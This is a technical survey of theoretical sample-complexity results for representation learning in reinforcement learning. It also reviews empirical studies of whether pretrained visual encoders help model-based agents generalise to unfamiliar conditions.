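In supervised learning, the learner sees inputs together with the right answers, such as images labelled with the distance to the next bend. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied a learner that has already seen $T$ related tasks with $n_1$ examples each and then meets a new task with only $n_2$. The input $x$ has $d$ numbers. In every task the answer depends on the same $k$ features of it:

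$$y = w_t^\top B^\top x + \text{noise}$$

The matrix $B$ holds $d \times k$ numbers and is the same for all tasks, while each task $t$ has its own $k$ weights $w_t$. The learner fits $B$ to the earlier tasks, freezes it, and fits only the new weights on the new task. Its expected error beyond the unavoidable noise, in units of the noise variance, is of order

$$\frac{dk}{n_1T} + \frac{k}{n_2}$$

A learner that starts from scratch has an error of order $d/n_2$, the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples available to estimate them.

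Suppose an engineer wants an error of 0.1 on a new task using the 64×64 colour image, with $d$ = 12,288, a code of $k$ = 32 numbers and $T$ = 100 earlier tasks. Learning the new task from scratch takes 12,288 / 0.1 = 122,880 examples. If each earlier task had 1,228,800 examples, the first term is 393,216 / 122,880,000 = 0.0032, and the new task needs only 32 / 0.0968, or about 331 examples. The full theorem also multiplies the first term by a logarithm, about 14 here, which raises the requirement to roughly 580 examples, still about 200 times fewer than learning from scratch.

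The 100 earlier tasks used 123 million examples, though. If the engineer collected them only for pretraining, it would take about 1,000 new tasks to save that many examples.

The proof also requires well over $d$ examples of each earlier task, which is about the number needed to learn that task alone. There must be at least $2k$ earlier tasks, and together they must use all $k$ features about equally. If all 100 tasks depended on the same 10 features, the other 22 could not be learned from any amount of their data. The earlier inputs must also vary in every direction in which the new ones do. If they vary only a hundredth as much in some direction, the first term can be 100 times larger. Training on daylight scenes and testing at night might cause this.

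A high-dimensional representation can serve as well as a low-dimensional one if the tasks rely mainly on a few of its directions. In the same paper, the researchers removed the limit on $k$ and penalised large weights instead. Representation learning still helped when the earlier tasks' weight vectors had a low "intrinsic rank", which is the square of the sum of their singular values divided by the sum of the squares. Suppose the weight vectors of 100 tasks have 10 singular values of 1 and 90 of 0.05. They span 100 directions, but their intrinsic rank is 14.5² / 10.225, or about 21.

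*Impact of Representation Learning in Linear Bandits* (2020) extended the benefit of a shared representation to decisions that last a single step, again assuming that all tasks share one linear map to a few features. Problems arise when a reward depends on a long sequence of decisions.

### A tree with one reward

The 2019 proof by Du and colleagues, a different team that also included Simon Du and Sham Kakade, concerns such sequences. They gave the agent features from which a linear formula estimates the Q-function of every policy, with an error of at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ or larger, where $H$ is the number of steps in a trial, the agent may still need a number of trials that grows exponentially with $H$. They proved this with an example:

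1. The world is a binary tree with $H$ levels. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. One leaf pays a reward of 1, and all the others pay nothing. The agent knows the whole map but not which leaf pays.
2. Each state has a random vector of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The feature vector for an action is the state's vector, placed in the first half of the entries for "left" and in the second half for "right".
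3. At each level, one action in one state leads towards the reward. If the weights of the linear formula equal that pair's feature vector, the formula gives 1 for the right pair and a number within $\delta$ of 0 for every other, so it is accurate everywhere.

With $H$ = 30 levels, the tree has 1,073,741,823 states and $2^{29}$ = 536,870,912 leaves. For $\delta$ = 0.1, the construction needs vectors of

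$$2 \times \lceil 8 \ln 2 \times 30 / 0.1^2 \rceil = 33{,}272$$

numbers, far fewer than a table with an entry for every state. But the correct weights depend on which leaf pays, and each trial tests one leaf. An agent that wants to succeed with 90% probability needs at least 0.9 × $2^{29}$, or about 483 million trials. At one trial per second, that would take 15 years.

A supervised learner could have a negligible average error on the same tree by predicting a reward of zero for every leaf, because it would be wrong about only one leaf in 537 million. An agent, however, has to find that leaf to earn any reward.

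In one variant of the example, a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, can represent the best policy exactly, with one weight for each level. Even with this one-number code, the agent still needs hundreds of millions of trials, because the 29 weights can encode a route to any leaf. In another variant, a demonstrator walks to the rewarded leaf once, and the agent can copy the route. Du and colleagues point out that imitation needs exponentially less data than reinforcement learning when the best policy is linear in the features. The third step is therefore safer for robots that learn from demonstrations than for agents that learn from reward.

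They argue that the example is not a rare exception, since almost any choice of features makes the tree hard. This shows that the difficulty comes from the tree. Many real tasks give feedback earlier. A driving agent that earns a point for each stretch of road learns within seconds that it has taken a bad turn, while the agent in the tree gets no feedback until the last step.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

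Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, replied that the result depends on how good the agent's policy must be. They began with a single choice among very many actions, where $d$ features predict each action's reward to within $\varepsilon$. To find an action at most $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ worse than the best, the agent needs to try only about $4d \ln \ln d + 16$ actions, however many there are. It tries a well-spread set of actions, fits a linear formula to their rewards, and uses the formula to estimate the rewards of the rest.

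| Number of features $d$ | Actions to try | Possible loss, as a multiple of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 175 | 18 |
| 512 | about 3,800 | 66 |
| 77,000 | about 746,000 | 787 |

An agent that must keep its loss close to $\varepsilon$ again needs exponentially many trials. With 512 features and a permitted loss of $2\varepsilon$, it may have to try over 4 million actions.

The table gives the most direct theoretical argument for short codes, because a longer vector amplifies the same error more. But longer vectors usually represent rewards more accurately. The code with 77,000 numbers, about the length of DINO-WM's, needs an $\varepsilon$ about 44 times smaller than that of the 32-number code for the amplified errors to be equal, and theory doesn't determine whether its $\varepsilon$ is that small.

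Supervised learning does not amplify $\varepsilon$ in this way. Lattimore and colleagues note that its average squared error after $n$ examples is of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$, with no $d$ multiplying $\varepsilon$. A supervised learner is judged on typical cases, whereas an agent looks for the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions whose errors are large and positive, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found the flaws in its world model.

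The guarantee for decisions over many steps assumes a simulator that can start from any state, and features that represent the values of all policies to within $\varepsilon$. The loss is then of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 100 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and about 111,000 for DreamerV3's 0.997, so the guarantee is of little use for long tasks unless the features are almost perfect.

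### Perfect features for the best policy

Perhaps the difficulty comes only from the error $\delta$. In 2013 Wen and Van Roy had found that an agent in a fully predictable world learns quickly if a linear formula gives the best policy's values exactly. It acts suboptimally in at most $d$ trials. Whether this holds when the world is partly random remained open until Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that it doesn't. Even with exact features and a simulator, the agent may need at least

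$$\min\big(e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\big)$$

queries, where $\Omega$ hides constant factors.

In one example, a single secret action is valuable, and the number of actions is exponential in $d$. An agent that misses the secret action gets a reward only at the last step, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with $H$. The agent must therefore either find the secret action by chance or wait for this very rare reward.

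The standard method has a related problem. It estimates values at the last step, uses them to estimate values at the step before, and works back to the start. In the worst case, the error grows by a factor of $2+\sqrt{2d}$ at every step. For $d = 32$, that is a factor of 10 per step and 100,000 over five steps.

The proof by Weisz and colleagues required a very large set of actions and left open what happens with only a few. Wang, Wang and Kakade proved in 2021 that an agent without a simulator can need exponentially many samples even when the best action beats all others by a fixed margin.

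### Features that predict what happens next

Learning becomes cheap if the features also describe how the world changes. In a linear Markov decision process, the features $\phi$ give both the reward and the transition probabilities by linear formulas:

$$R(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \beta, \qquad P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s')$$

Suppose an agent has any estimate $V$ of the values of the next states, good or bad. The value of an action is then

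$$R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s') = \phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\beta + \sum_{s'}\psi(s')V(s')\Big)$$

which is again linear in the same $d$ features. Each step backwards in time therefore stays inside the set of functions the agent can represent, and the number of trials grows only polynomially with $d$ and $H$. The features in the binary tree fail this test in an instructive way. They give each transition probability to within $\delta$, but the errors over half a billion possible next states can add up to far more than 1. Du and colleagues note that learning is cheap if the total error over all next states is small.

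All of this assumes that the agent already has the features, but in practice an encoder has to learn them. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) asked whether a task that is easy to learn from its hidden states stays easy when the agent sees only images of them. They assumed that each image belongs to exactly one hidden state and that the right encoder is in a known list of candidates.

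A task that is easy when the agent knows the underlying state often becomes hard when the agent must infer that state from observations. In one counterexample, there are $N$ trees with $N$ leaves each, and the agent starts in a random tree. It earns a reward if it reaches the leaf whose number matches the tree's number. The agent knows all the rules, but its observations shift the tree numbers by an unknown amount. For $N$ = 1,048,576, specifying the shift takes only 20 bits, but each trial tests roughly one possible shift, so the agent needs on the order of $N/\log N$ trials, or about 76,000.

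If a simulator revealed the true tree number after each trial, one trial would be enough to work out the shift. Amortila and colleagues proved more generally that if the learner sees the hidden states after each training trial, any algorithm that is efficient on the hidden states can be turned into one that is efficient on images. Robots that practise in simulation can get this information, because the simulator stores the position of every object.

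Without such help, assumptions about transitions sometimes still make learning sample-efficient, but assumptions about values mostly do not. An agent can learn from few samples when the task has a small number of hidden states or is a low-rank process, which is a linear process whose features the agent doesn't know. This is not so when the code merely merges states with equal best values, a condition close to what Rakelly and colleagues call sufficiency for the Q-function.

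The most general positive condition in the paper is pushforward coverability:

$$C = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{s,a,s'} \frac{P(s'|s,a)}{\mu(s')}$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over next states. $C$ is small if a single $\mu$ covers well all the states that any action might lead to. It is at most the number of hidden states, and at most $d$ in a low-rank process. The number of trials is polynomial in $C$, the number of actions and the horizon, and depends on the number of candidate encoders only through its logarithm. In the 30-level tree, $\mu$ has to spread over $2^{29}$ leaves and each move leads to one of them with certainty, so $C$ is $2^{29}$. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the tree, and the lower bound shows why none exists.

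### When a second task is provably cheaper

Pretraining is meant to make later tasks easier to learn, but this has to be proved separately. *Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) considers two tasks that differ only in how the agent observes them, for example because an engineer has rotated the coordinates or replaced one sensor with ten. A linear map turns the new features back into the old ones. The agent learns this map by carrying out the same sequence of actions in both tasks and matching the average features at each step. It then runs its old policy on the translated features and needs no reward in the new task.

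After $n$ trials, the loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H\,d}{n\,\lambda_{\min}}}$$

up to logarithms. The quantity $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the average features, and it measures how well the actions move the features in their least-explored direction. At best it is about $1/d$. The proof assumes no more features than there are steps in a trial. With $d$ = 30 and $H$ = 30, a loss of 1 out of a possible total reward of 30 then takes about 27,000 trials. An agent that starts from scratch with features exact only for the best policy faces the exponential bound of Weisz and colleagues. Even in a linear process, where learning from scratch is cheap, the best achievable loss is larger by a factor of about $H$.

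The assumption is strong because the two tasks share their dynamics and rewards. Mahajan and colleagues describe other proofs for low-rank processes, in which an agent explores a first task without reward, learns features from it and uses them in a second task. Such results require the first task to reveal the features that matter in the second, a requirement similar to the diversity condition in supervised learning.

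### Bisimulation

Since features that only represent values can leave learning expensive, a designer may want a stricter standard for a good representation. Bisimulation is an old candidate. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group $G$ of bisimilar states:

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in G} P(s'|s,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s'|t,a)$$

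A code that merges only bisimilar states loses nothing that affects reward, now or later, whatever the agent does.

Sufficiency for the Q-function is a weaker condition than bisimulation. Suppose every action in state A gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the trial, while every action in state B gives no reward and leads to a reward of 1 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, every action in either state has a value of 0.9. A representation can therefore merge the two states and still be sufficient for the Q-function, but a world model that uses it can't predict whether the next reward is 0.9 or 0. Bisimulation keeps the states separate because their immediate rewards differ.

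Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers use a distance instead:

$$D(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a)-R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot|s,a),P(\cdot|t,a)\big)\Big)$$

$W$ is the average distance, measured by $D$, that one set of next states has to move to match the other. The best achievable values of two states never differ by more than $D$. If two states differ only in the colour of a billboard, $D$ is 0 and an encoder can drop the colour, whereas $D$ is large if they differ in the colour of a traffic light.

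In the binary tree, bisimulation reduces the billion states to 59 groups. The top level has one state. Each level below it has two groups, one containing only the state on the path to the reward and the other containing all the states that can no longer lead to it. The states in the second group are bisimilar because no action taken there leads to a reward. An agent given this code would need at most 118 trials, one for each combination of group and action. But an engineer can't build the code without knowing which leaf holds the reward, and finding that leaf takes the 483 million trials that the code was meant to save.

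The same example shows a conflict between compactness and reuse. If the reward moves to another leaf, the 59 groups are wrong. A code that must work for every possible reward position can't merge any two states. So the smallest representations that meet this standard are specific to one task, which supports learning features within the task. Amortila and colleagues left open whether bisimulation keeps learning sample-efficient when the agent must also decode its observations.

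### Why a general agent must contain a model

The results so far concern what an agent can do with a given representation, but one can also ask what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

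Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "open the valve, then reach the door", or a choice between two such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. ($\delta$ here is a failure rate, unrelated to the approximation error in the tree.) From the agent's choices alone, an algorithm can then estimate every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

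$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to push a lever 100 times and get a green light either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. The algorithm varies the threshold to find where the agent switches goals, which shows roughly how often the lever produces a green light.

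With a failure rate of 10%, the bound works out as follows.

| Longest goal, in sub-goals | Error for an event with probability 0.5 | Error for an event with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

An agent that handles goals of 100 steps must estimate the probabilities of likely events fairly well, but it may treat an event that happens once in 100 tries as impossible, because the error in its estimate can be larger than the probability itself. For a self-driving car, that event could be a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

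Richens and colleagues also proved that agents whose goals concern only the immediate next step need no model. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents on random experience and recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

The proof assumes a finite, fully observed world and a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the world or follow a stochastic policy, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to build a world model.

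None of this implies that the representation is small. The theorem concerns information that an observer can extract from the agent's behaviour, and it doesn't limit the number of neurons or dimensions that hold it. In the 20-state test, the complete model is a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. If anything, wide competence makes compression harder, because an agent that can receive any state as a goal has to tell all the states apart. But a simple rule may generate a large table. Ivashkov and colleagues' dot could be in thousands of places, and two numbers were enough to describe each one. The size a representation needs depends on the structure of the world and the range of goals, neither of which appears in the bound.

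The theorem also doesn't settle whether to build an explicit world model or train a policy end to end. Richens and colleagues argue for building explicit models, since an agent can't become general without learning one anyway. A researcher who trains policies end to end can reply that the agent will then learn the model without special effort. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses its model for planning, or that learning it explicitly takes fewer trials.

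Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "world model". For Richens and colleagues, a world model predicts the probability of every transition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the term more loosely, so that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. An agent with a limited set of goals may well need only the looser kind.

An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a warning light and a rising temperature always appear together. An agent can pursue any goal in that world without knowing which one causes the other, but if an engineer rewires the light, the agent needs to know. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. So the theorem about goals does not guarantee that an agent can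 handle distribution shift.

### Which assumptions matter, and how to check them

The proofs sort the possible assumptions as follows. "Cheap" means that the number of trials grows polynomially with the number of features and steps.

| What the features provide | Cost of learning from reward |
|---|---|
| The best policy, exactly | Can be exponential |
| The best policy's values, exactly, in a partly random world | Can be exponential |
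| The best policy's values, exactly, in a predictable world | Cheap |
| Every policy's values, with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ or more | Can be exponential |
| Every policy's values, with an error well below $1/\sqrt{d}$ | Cheap with a simulator, for short horizons |
| Rewards and transitions, by linear formulas | Cheap |

Most of the positive results involve a low-dimensional representation, but low dimension alone is never enough for sample-efficient learning. The reliable results are for features that predict what follows an action, which gives some theoretical support for training encoders by prediction.

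An engineer can test several of these assumptions on a frozen encoder. To check whether the features describe transitions, the engineer can draw random functions of the next state's code and fit a linear formula that predicts each function's average value from the current features and the action. Large errors mean that value estimates will drift as the algorithm works backwards. A low average error on old data isn't enough, because a new policy visits new states. The engineer should also measure the error, including the worst cases, on fresh data collected with the improved policy.

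Coverage is easier to measure. If the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is close to zero, the data leave some direction almost unexplored. For transfer, the engineer can compare how much the features vary in each direction on the old and new tasks. If they vary a hundredth as much in some direction on the old tasks, the supervised bound requires 100 times as much old data. The singular values of the earlier tasks' weights show whether those tasks were diverse. If the largest is 50 times the smallest, some features have had hardly any training signal.

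A representation can pass these checks and still be bad. An engineer who tested the binary tree's features on a million random leaves would have about a 0.2% chance of including the one with the reward. If the sample missed that leaf, a formula that predicts zero everywhere would get a perfect score. Hints along the way, a demonstration or a short horizon reduce the risk of missing the reward more reliably than any measurement of the representation.

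## Whether pretrained features help in unfamiliar conditions

Many proofs about transfer require the earlier data to vary in every direction in which the new data will. This condition fails when a robot learns in a bright laboratory and then works in a dim kitchen. Engineers hope that an encoder trained on millions of varied images will make up for the missing variation. Two studies tested this in similar agents and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they changed different things between training and testing.

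### What can change

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of a change in appearance. The states, the actions, the transition probabilities $P$ and the reward $R$ stay the same, and only the observation function $\Omega$, which turns a state into an image, is different. The same policy $\pi$ then earns an expected return $J$ under each observation function, and the generalisation gap is

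$$\Delta(\pi) = |J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)|$$

Other changes alter more than $\Omega$:

| Kind of change | Example for a driving agent | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance | Fog, night, a different road surface | Only the images |
| New objects | An unfamiliar type of lorry | The images, and often shapes and movement |
| New dynamics | Ice, worn brakes | What an action leads to |
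| New goals | A different destination | What earns reward |

A visual encoder can remove the effect of a new appearance by giving the foggy road nearly the same code as the clear one. It can do much less about the other changes. He and Xu describe the difference with a bound from the theory of two-way prediction, which they offer as a vocabulary and not as a guarantee for robots:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda^*$$

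Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, $d$ measures how different the old and new inputs are relative to the rules the learner can choose from, and $\lambda^*$ is the lowest combined error any single rule can achieve on the two tasks. A good encoder can shrink $d$. But if the right answer for every image is "left" in the old task and "right" in the new one, a rule that is correct on an image in one task is wrong on it in the other, so $\lambda^*$ is 1 and no encoder can reduce it.

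### Held-out colours, sizes and objects

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put pretrained encoders, including CLIP, R3M, VC-1 and DINOv2, into two agents with world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. They froze each encoder and passed its output through one trainable linear layer. For comparison, they ran the agents with their normal encoders, trained from scratch, and with autoencoders pretrained on images of the task.

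Five of the ten tasks used simple jointed figures, four used a robot arm, and in one the agent collected objects in a set of rooms. Depending on the task, the researchers varied background colours, body sizes (by up to 30% either way), the colours and shapes of objects, or the combinations of objects and positions. The agents trained on 80% of the variations and were tested on the other 20%. For the figure and arm tasks, the team trained six DreamerV3 agents per encoder and task, 756 in all, and tested each for 200 episodes.

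Agents trained from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with pretrained encoders, and they had a higher average score on the held-out variations than agents with any pretrained encoder. VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that did well on both the figures and the robot arm. The autoencoders also did worse than training from scratch, even though they had trained on images of the task, so a mismatch between photographs and simulators cannot fully explain the result.

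To look for the cause, Schneider and colleagues trained agents on a pendulum task and compared their world models' predictions with 200 recorded trajectories. Encoders with larger errors in predicted reward had lower task scores (a correlation of −0.66, $p$ = 0.004), but errors in the predicted next state were hardly related to scores (−0.22, $p$ = 0.4). They suggest that pretraining without reward can leave out what the reward depends on. In two-dimensional maps of the agents' codes, states with high and low reward were further apart when the encoder was trained from scratch.

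This explanation is plausible but not established. The pendulum was not one of the ten tasks, and with one pretrained encoder the agent had low reward errors but still played badly. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 depends much more on reconstructing images than on the reward signal. In the experiments with frozen encoders, DreamerV3 reconstructed the encoder's output instead of the image, so training could not recover details the encoder had dropped, and this loss may have mattered more than the missing reward.

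### A new table and bad weather

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) suspected that these tests were too mild, because the agents had already seen colour vary in training before they were tested on a new one. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they therefore changed things that had stayed constant throughout training.

The experiments used DreamerV3 with an encoder trained from scratch, CLIP, or the smallest DINOv2 network. The pretrained encoders were frozen, fine-tuned only in the last quarter of their layers, or fully fine-tuned. In one task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist picked up an object from a table. The mild test used unfamiliar objects in an outer ring of positions, and the hard test added a darker wood texture to the table. In the other task, a car drove along a motorway among 40 other vehicles. It trained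 in bright, mostly sunny weather, and the tests added cloud, rain and fog, and then darkness.

Jones and colleagues scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the theoretical maximum is 1. The table shows the percentage of its return that each type of agent lost when conditions changed from familiar to unfamiliar. A loss above 100% means the agent did worse than a random policy.

| Encoder | Darker table | Cloud, rain and fog | Darkness with heavy fog |
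|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 106% | 79% | 87% |
| Pretrained, fully fine-tuned | Worse than random | Kept a substantial return | Collapsed |
| Pretrained, last quarter fine-tuned | 28% (DINOv2) | Held up | Held up |
| Pretrained, frozen | Return stayed high | 6% (DINOv2) | 33% (DINOv2) |

On the darker table, the arms that failed tended to turn their cameras away from it. In the mild test, the average loss across all agents was only 4.7%, and the encoder trained from scratch did best. This repeats the result of Schneider and colleagues.

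Pretraining didn't make learning faster, by a measure that counts the steps an agent needs to reach 90% of its own best return:

| Encoder | Driving: median steps (range) | Table: median steps (range) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 193,000 (64,000–217,000) | 729,000 (602,000–787,000) |
| DINOv2, fully fine-tuned | 265,000 (260,000–275,000) | 601,000 (504,000–686,000) |
| DINOv2, last quarter fine-tuned | 298,000 (284,000–323,000) | 618,000 (450,000–631,000) |
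| DINOv2, frozen | 218,000 (196,000–283,000) | 559,000 (514,000–627,000) |

The from-scratch agent had the lowest median in driving and the highest of these four on the table. Jones and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two encoders, but they trained only three agents per encoder and task. There are only 20 ways to divide six agents into two groups of three, so if their permutation test shuffled whole training runs, as such tests usually do, its $p$-value could not fall below 0.1. The lack of a gain in speed is more convincing because Schneider and colleagues also found none with six runs.

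Pretraining may have saved so little experience because perception was evidently not the slowest part for this agent to learn. In the training records for the driving task, the error in reconstructing images settled within 25,000 steps for every encoder, and the from-scratch encoder reached the lowest error. The reward error settled within 50,000 steps, while the error in predicting the next state took about 150,000. This limits how far we can generalise from the 2019 experiments by Yarats and colleagues, in which learning from images took far more data than learning from physical measurements.

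### Why the studies disagree

The kind of change explains most of the conflict. Jones and colleagues used the same trained arms for both tests on the table, and the ranking of the encoders reversed when the texture changed. The agent learns to ignore a colour that varies during training, because an encoder that relies on it makes errors. But if the table always looks the same, the agent can learn to use the wood grain as a landmark.

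Another part of the explanation is that a frozen encoder can't specialise in the training scene, which lowers performance somewhat in familiar conditions but protects the agent in new ones. On the table, more fine-tuning gave higher returns in familiar conditions, consistent with Hansen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning reduces the mismatch with pretraining images. But full fine-tuning also destroyed much of what the encoders had learned. They became far worse at recognising ordinary photographs, and their codes for the old and new tables separated into distinct clusters. Fine-tuning only the last quarter of the encoder gave the highest return under the hardest change in three of four comparisons.

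Srivastava and colleagues name three untested differences that might explain why DINOv2 helped in their work but not in that of Schneider and colleagues: whether the changed feature varies in training, how much the simulated scenes look like real interiors, and the single linear layer after the frozen encoder. The linear layer is the least likely cause, because Schneider and colleagues found that several non-linear layers made a negligible difference, and Jones and colleagues also used a single layer. The realism of the scenes can't explain the reversal on the table, where only the scene's texture differed, but it may explain why pretrained encoders did especially badly on the simple figures.

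Srivastava and colleagues also tested the effect of appearance more cleanly, by changing one visual feature at a time in their simulated houses, where agents search for a named object. The table gives average success across eight types of agent.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Extra clutter | 94% |
| Lighting | 92% |
| Other objects replaced | 90% |
| Sky | 89% |
| Goal object replaced by another of its type | 86% |
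| Materials of walls, floors and ceilings | 66% |

With every change combined, TD-MPC2 succeeded in 51% of attempts with its own encoder and 83% with frozen DINOv2 features. The success rate of PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, rose from 29% to 66% with the same features. Schneider and colleagues had found little benefit from pretrained encoders in two agents, including TD-MPC2, but these results show that a pretrained encoder can help an agent with a world model when the change is new to it.

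The size of a change in the image is a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Replacing the goal object (one bed with another, say) shifted the colour distribution by about one grey level out of 255, but cut PPO's success from 94% to 58%. New lighting shifted it by about five grey levels without reducing success. The losses from separate changes also don't add up to the loss from all of them together. PPO's separate losses sum to 94 points, but it lost 64 when the changes were combined. TD-MPC2's separate losses sum to 34 points, but it lost 45.

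Each house had one goal in a fixed place, so agents may have memorised the route, and they may have used the walls to work out where they were. In one house, no type of agent succeeded in more than half of its attempts after all the changes.

### Which encoders hold up

Performance depends on the choice of pretrained encoder. In the fully changed houses, PPO succeeded in 66% of attempts with DINOv2 but only 25% with an encoder trained by masked reconstruction, a lower rate than training from scratch achieved. Burns and colleagues looked for a property that would predict such differences.

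Burns, Witzel and colleagues compared 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated robot-arm tasks in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023). They trained 60 imitation policies on each encoder, then changed the lighting and textures or added one, three or nine distracting objects. Encoders designed for robots, such as R3M, did very well in familiar scenes but no better than ordinary image encoders in changed ones, where the best of them ranked seventh of the 15. The success rate of one encoder pretrained on pictures of people handling objects fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

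Among vision transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how well the encoder separated objects from their background, although nobody had trained it to do so. A transformer's attention weights show which parts of an image contribute most to its summary. Burns and colleagues compared the highlighted region $A$ with the object's true outline $B$ using the Jaccard index:

$$\text{Jaccard index} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

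The index is the number of patches shared by the object and the attention map, divided by the number in either. If the object covers 20 patches and the attention highlights 30, with 15 in both, the index is 15/35 = 0.43. Among transformers, neither ImageNet accuracy nor a preference for shape over texture predicted robustness, though shape preference was a promising predictor for convolutional networks.

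Burns and colleagues also tested a physical robot, which learned to pick up a screwdriver from 50 demonstrations and then had to do so with new lighting and a new screwdriver position. It succeeded in four of ten trials when its encoder started from MoCo-v3, which has a high segmentation score, and in none when it started from MVP, an encoder made for control. These are too few trials to establish the rule, but the failures fit it, because the robot with MVP could not locate the screwdriver.

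Jones and colleagues found correlations of about 0.8 between the Jaccard index and returns under their hardest changes. Unlike Burns and colleagues, they also found strong correlations with ImageNet accuracy (0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the table). Their comparison included fine-tuned encoders, for which low accuracy mostly reflects forgetting. Segmentation can't be the only factor, since fine-tuning the last quarter of the layers worsened it and often improved generalisation.

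An encoder must also supply enough detail about where things are. In the driving task, frozen CLIP had much lower returns than every other encoder, even in sunny weather. Jones and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that CLIP's features lack dense spatial information until they are fine-tuned. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) reports that a frozen encoder's single summary vector is not enough for precise manipulation. Its agents, which learn in simulation and then act in the real world, use separate features for each image patch. The encoder stays frozen so that it can't specialise in simulated images.

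A frozen encoder can still be sensitive to changes in the image. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) estimated actions from the frozen features of V-JEPA 2. The estimates had an $R^2$ of 0.40 on clean input but −4.66 under the worst disturbance, which is far worse than always guessing the average action.

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 compact representations with variational autoencoders, then more than 10,000 policies for a simulated robot. Many policies coped with realistic changes, including the move from simulation to a real robot. How well a simple prediction task generalised from a representation reliably predicted how well the policies using it would, so an engineer who can't test every representation on a robot may use such a task instead. The study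 directly supports starting from low-dimensional pretrained codes, but it compared such codes only with one another and therefore doesn't show that their small size made the policies robust.

### Robustness without pretraining

Two methods from 2026 make agents that learn from scratch more robust, which raises the question of whether they need outside images at all.

In a simple platform game, Zelezetsky and colleagues found that an encoder trained under fixed visuals produced codes that varied mostly along a few directions, and that new visuals shifted the codes mostly along those same directions. The ten directions with the most variance in training accounted for 87.5% of the shift in the average code when the background changed, 96.1% when the researchers added distracting figures, and 85.2% when they changed the agent's own appearance. A low effective dimension therefore gives no protection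 by itself, because a new background can shift the code along the directions that the policy uses.

Their remedy is to add noise along the leading directions during training:

$$\hat z = z + \sum_i p\,\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the codes along it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The strength $p$ worked best at around 0.9, so a direction in which the codes vary by 10 units gets noise of 9 units, and one in which they vary by 0.1 gets 0.09. The method raised returns under changed visuals by up to 20% in the platform game, and to about 20, compared with 13, in a simulated door-opening task. Noise of equal size in every direction did worse than no noise. The researchers report the best strength and schedule for each task, which makes the method look better than it is. Its advantage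 shrank when they inverted the colours or combined several changes, because the codes then moved in directions that training had not covered.

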